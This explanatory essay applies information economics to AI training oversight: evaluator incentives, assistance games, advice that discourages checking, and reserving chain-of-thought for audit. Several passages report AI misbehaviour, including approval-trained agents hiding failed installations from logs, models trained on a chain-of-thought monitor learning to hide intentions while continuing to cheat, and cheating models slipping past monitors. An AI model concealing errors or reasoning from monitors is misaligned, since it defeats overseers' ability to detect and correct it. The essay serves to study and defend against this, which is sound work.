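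If the employer can also find out whether the contractor is able, it will want to keep an able contractor even after a failure, because a replacement might be worse. The contractor can predict this and has no reason to take care. The employer therefore does worse when it sees both the result and the contractor's ability than when it sees only the result, even though it has more information.

Human evaluators may reconsider a penalty after reading an agent's explanation of a failure. If they give credit when the failure looks like bad luck, they reduce the difference in reward between careful and careless work. A developer can restore that difference by asking some evaluators to score results without seeing the explanation. A training algorithm that applies a fixed reward rule avoids this problem because it doesn't revise penalties.

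Andrea Prat showed in 2005 that seeing someone's choices can do harm even if seeing their results doesn't. Suppose a bug is in the usual place 70% of the time. Half of programmers are strong and always find it. The other half are weak and find it 60% of the time, so programmers who follow their own reading of the code are right 80% of the time on average. Programmers don't know which group they are in. An evaluator scores each of them by the probability that they are strong, and learns whether the fix worked in only a quarter of cases.

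If the evaluator sees nothing else, programmers get the best scores by following their own reading. But if the evaluator also sees where each programmer looked, choosing the usual place looks more competent, because strong programmers choose it 70% of the time and weak ones 54%. A programmer whose reading points to an unusual place can then expect a score of 0.48 for choosing the usual place and 0.39 for following the reading. Once programmers learn this, they all choose the usual place and are right only 70% of the time. The evaluator can also no longer learn anything about their ability from their choices.

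The harm comes from scoring people by how able they seem instead of by a rule fixed in advance, and some oversight signals work the same way. An evaluator who marks each step by whether it looks like what a competent programmer would do may penalise a correct but unusual step, and a reward model trained on those marks will do the same. This is a reason to be careful with step marks when the model knows more about the problem than the evaluator. If the evaluator reliably learned whether each fix worked, the incentive in this example would disappear.

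### When a helpful assistant shows a person less

In these examples, the employer and the employee have different goals. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether an assistant with the same reward function as a person would ever give them less information. In their model, only the person knows the reward function, and both see only part of the situation. An action interferes with the person's observations if another action has the same effects and immediate reward, but gives the person a signal that contains the first action's signal and isn't contained in it.

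Their first example resembles the log that hides a failed installation. An assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only when the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals errors, whereas Lang and colleagues found that training on an evaluator's approval can favour hiding them. Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant never needs to interfere if it has no information the person lacks.

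They found three reasons for interfering in other cases.

The first is to pass on private information. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software library and will install one of them. The assistant can see which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, but it can only communicate this by removing versions from the list. If it removes the incompatible ones, the person sees fewer versions but makes a better choice.

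The second is to learn what the person wants. In another example, a person choosing between two computers cares strongly whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary processors. If both computers have ordinary processors, the person's choice won't reveal this preference. An assistant that will later choose on the person's behalf can make one of them look as if it has graphics processors and see which the person picks.

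The third is to prevent mistakes. A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. With the summary, the person chooses between an expected value of 4 and 0. Under Boltzmann noise with $\beta = 1$, the average payoffs are

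$$\text{summary: } \frac{4}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{7}{1+e^{-7}} \approx 3.86$$

The manual contains the summary but does slightly worse, because a person who knows that the better setting is worth only 1 picks the wrong one 27% of the time. This result depends on the noise model, and real readers might make fewer mistakes after reading the manual. But it illustrates how a person who can't ignore information without effort may do better without it.

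These cases appear to contradict the rule that information can't hurt. Emmons and colleagues resolve the contradiction for the first case by looking at the assistant's whole policy. If the person knows that the assistant removes every incompatible version, they can tell from the shortened list exactly which versions are safe to install, which they couldn't tell from the full list. So removing a version loses information when considered alone, but the policy of removing incompatible versions adds information.

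They proved that there is always a best pair of policies, one for the assistant and one for the person, in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this wider sense. The proof's main idea is that of the easy direction of Blackwell's theorem. If the assistant's policy gives the person less information than it could, a more informative policy can replace it and the person can garble what they see, so the pair does as well as before.

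The proof assumes that the person knows the assistant's policy and responds to it perfectly. The other two reasons for interfering remain because they involve people who don't. In the example with two computers, the person could signal the preference by a prearranged code, such as choosing the first computer to mean "graphics processors". Nobody would do this without an agreement, and interfering would be unnecessary if the person could simply state the preference. In the example with the manual, the person makes mistakes, and no change of definition can remove those.

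Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing one of five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. When the assistant knew nothing that the person didn't, each additional product it hid lowered the average payoff. When it did, hiding some products helped, but hiding too many made too little use of what only the person knew. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product.

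So an evaluator can't conclude that an agent's policy is harmful just because the agent left something out. A summary that leaves out irrelevant files and a log that leaves out errors are both garblings of the full record. But the theorem covers only assistants that share the person's reward function, and developers can't yet verify that a model does. For training, it seems safer to keep the full record and let evaluators choose between it and a summary.

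### Several people with the same information

Blackwell's order also needs changes when several people act on a signal, because each person's best choice depends on what the others know. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) gives an example with two rock bands that are in the same city on the same dates. A storm will come either today or tomorrow, and each band must pick one day to perform. If both know when the storm is coming, both play on the dry day and split the audience, for a profit of \$1 million each. If only the first band knows, the second picks a day at random. The first band then earns \$1.8 million on average and the second \$450,000. Telling the second band about the weather raises its profit but lowers the total from \$2.25 million to \$2 million.

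The total can fall because the bands compete for the same fans. If everyone has the same payoff and they choose the best joint plan, more information can't lower the result, because they can agree to ignore it. This distinction matters for methods such as debate, where giving both debating models more information may change how they argue without helping the evaluator.

Lagziel and colleagues extend containment to this setting by comparing sources that make public announcements to players who already have some private information. One source dominates another if, in every game, it can reproduce the full set of equilibrium outcomes that any of the other's announcements would produce. For announcements without randomness, the first source must be able to give all the players the same beliefs simultaneously as the second would, and matching each player's beliefs separately isn't enough. When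 announcements can be random and the players' information forms a single block of common knowledge, the first source must be able to tell apart every pair of states that the second can.

Even for one person, private information can make the signal that contains more the less useful one. The careful grader's verdict, which is right 90% of the time, contains the quick grader's. Suppose the developer already has a record of which quick verdicts were wrong, but not the verdicts themselves. The quick verdict would then reveal the truth every time, while the careful verdict, if the errors are independent, would still be wrong 10% of the time. Lagziel and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Brooks and colleagues on when one signal is better than another whatever else a person knows. Every value of the better signal must either reveal the truth or determine the value of the other signal. A score meets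 this condition when compared with a pass/fail label that the developer derives from it, but the careful verdict doesn't meet it when compared with the quick one.

### Advice that stops people checking

Before evaluators judge an output, developers increasingly show them a model's critique or verdict, and the evaluators must then decide how much to check themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, preprint, September 2026) analyses how advice affects this decision. In the paper's setup, a person receives advice, chooses how much further information to gather at a cost, and then acts. The paper measures the quality of the final action without subtracting the cost of gathering information, because an outside observer often sees only the action.

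Their main example is a medical treatment with three possible conditions:

| Condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.3 | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 0.6 | −3 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 |

Not treating is worth 0. Without advice, the doctor runs some tests, which cost more the more information they provide. The tests cost 0.244, and the average value of the decision is 0.364. An AI system then identifies every severe case perfectly, and the doctor treats those patients without further tests. For everyone else, the chance that treatment would be harmful is now two in three, and looking for the low-risk patients who would benefit is no longer worth the doctor's effort. The average value of the decision falls to $0.1 \times 3 = 0.30$, which is 17.6% less than without advice.

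The doctor isn't making a mistake, because the doctor's own result, after subtracting the cost of the tests, rises from 0.120 to 0.30. The loss falls on anyone who cares about the decisions but doesn't do the checking, such as a developer who buys labels. If an evaluator sees a critic's report and stops reading the code, the developer gets a cheaper label that may be worse. A developer who notices this can pay for the extra checking or require it.

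Chen and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, this kind of harm cannot happen when there are only two possible truths. In their model, advice about whether a program is correct or incorrect can therefore never lower the quality of a rational evaluator's decision. With three or more truths, advice can lower it, because settling one question may make another no longer worth investigating. In a second example with four categories, advice draws attention away from three important categories towards a routine one, though the loss is only about 0.6%.

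They also proved that wherever such harmful advice exists, there is a series of signals, each containing the one before, along which decision quality first falls and then rises. In one such series from the medical example, quality falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.30 as the system goes from never giving its advice to always giving it. If the system then also reveals the exact condition in a growing share of cases, quality rises towards 0.60, and it returns to the doctor's level without advice when that share reaches about 21%. A developer who improves a critic a little at a time could therefore see labels get worse before they get better.

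These results assume ideally rational people, and the preprint reports no experiments with real ones. Real evaluators may trust a critic too much, which would add to the harm, or distrust it and keep checking. Chen and colleagues recommend recording both what people finally decide and how much they check after receiving advice.

### Keeping a signal for audit

If rewarding a signal would make it less informative, a developer can leave it out of the reward and use it only to inspect the system. The most prominent example is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A monitor that reads both the chain of thought and the answer has at least as much information as one that reads only the answer. On a programming task, it can notice a plan to cheat that isn't visible in the finished program.

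OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that training a model on a monitor's verdict about its chain of thought can teach it to hide its intentions while most of the misbehaviour continues. OpenAI recommended against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), called the ability to monitor chains of thought potentially fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

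OpenAI included the same principle in guidelines for reinforcement learning that it published on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines state that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning. This is a form of commitment, because a grader that can't see the reasoning can't reward it, even if whoever writes the grader's instructions later forgets why that matters.

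OpenAI found that it had accidentally let graders read the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. Its published analysis gave evidence that this had not made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed. So some exposure may do little damage, and the effect probably depends on how much of the reward comes from what the grader reads in the chain.

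An audit also has to lead to some action, and that action can put pressure on the signal too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 training runs produce a model that cheats. A monitor that played no part in training flags 95% of these models and none of the others. If the developer discards every flagged model, one of the remaining 81 cheats (1.2%). Now suppose the developer trains on the monitor's verdicts and then discards the flagged models. Training reduces the number of cheating models to 10, but the monitor now catches only half of them, so five of the remaining 95 cheat (5.3%).

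Training on the verdict would be the better choice if it prevented nearly all the cheating, which here means reducing the number of cheating models from 20 to about two. Audit also wastes more work, since the developer discards 19 runs instead of five. No developer can afford to discard 19 of its largest runs, so in practice developers would change something after each flag and train again. Each round selects for models that the monitor doesn't flag, including any that cheat undetected. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a reward on every attempt, but it grows with the number of rounds.

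### What it costs to hold a signal back

The developer spends computation on an audit signal but gets no direct training benefit from it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation for the activity it covers. Monitors inspect that activity as the model generates each token, and automated investigators examine suspicious cases. For serious alerts, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. In Zhang and Fang's terms, OpenAI uses the signal to stop bad runs early instead of rewarding good ones.

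Leaving the chain out of the training signal also affects what developers can show users. OpenAI notes that an unrestricted chain may contain material that breaks its content policies, so a separate model may have to summarise or clean it before users see it.

The biggest drawback of grading only the answer is probably what the model fails to learn. The model is rewarded even when it reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, and on hard problems where every attempt fails, it gets no reward at all. Grading the reasoning could help in both cases, and OpenAI acknowledges that training on the chain of thought may improve performance in the short run.

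The case for training on a richer signal is strongest when the signal is hard to fool. If a program such as Lean checks every line of a formal proof, an agent can pass only by writing a valid proof of the statement, apart from bugs in the checker. Leaving that signal out of training would gain almost nothing. The case is weaker for grades on a written explanation that is part of the answer, though stronger than for grades on the model's private chain of thought. A developer can train on the explanation grades and still reserve the private chain of thought for audit, but the same model writes both, so habits it learns in one may carry over to the other.

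A developer with several checks can also train on some and hold out the rest. The held-out checks are useful only if they fail in different cases from the ones used in training. If two monitors miss the same kinds of cheating, training on one will spoil the other too, even though the developer never used it as a reward. The developer can test for this by training a small model on one monitor and measuring how well the other still works.

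A signal can lose information even if no grader ever sees it. *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, an Understanding AI report on the dismissal of three safety researchers, describes a recent change to OpenAI's models that lets them do more computation before writing each token of the chain of thought. This seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less of their reasoning in the text. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. The study attributes this partly to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. It also found that, in some tests, models with more control over what they write in the chain were no better at evading monitors, so a less complete chain isn't proof of concealment.

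According to the same magazine, a smaller model that writes a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one that writes a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a developer who chose it would be using extra computation to keep the signal informative.

The table can change at any point, so a developer has to measure it more than once. OpenAI has released tests of how much monitors can learn from a model's reasoning, and has added results for several earlier models so that readers can follow the trend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company runs such evaluations during training as well as before release. Testing only before release shows that a signal has deteriorated, but repeated tests during training can also show when the deterioration began. The developer then has a chance to find the cause and go back to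 an earlier version of the model.
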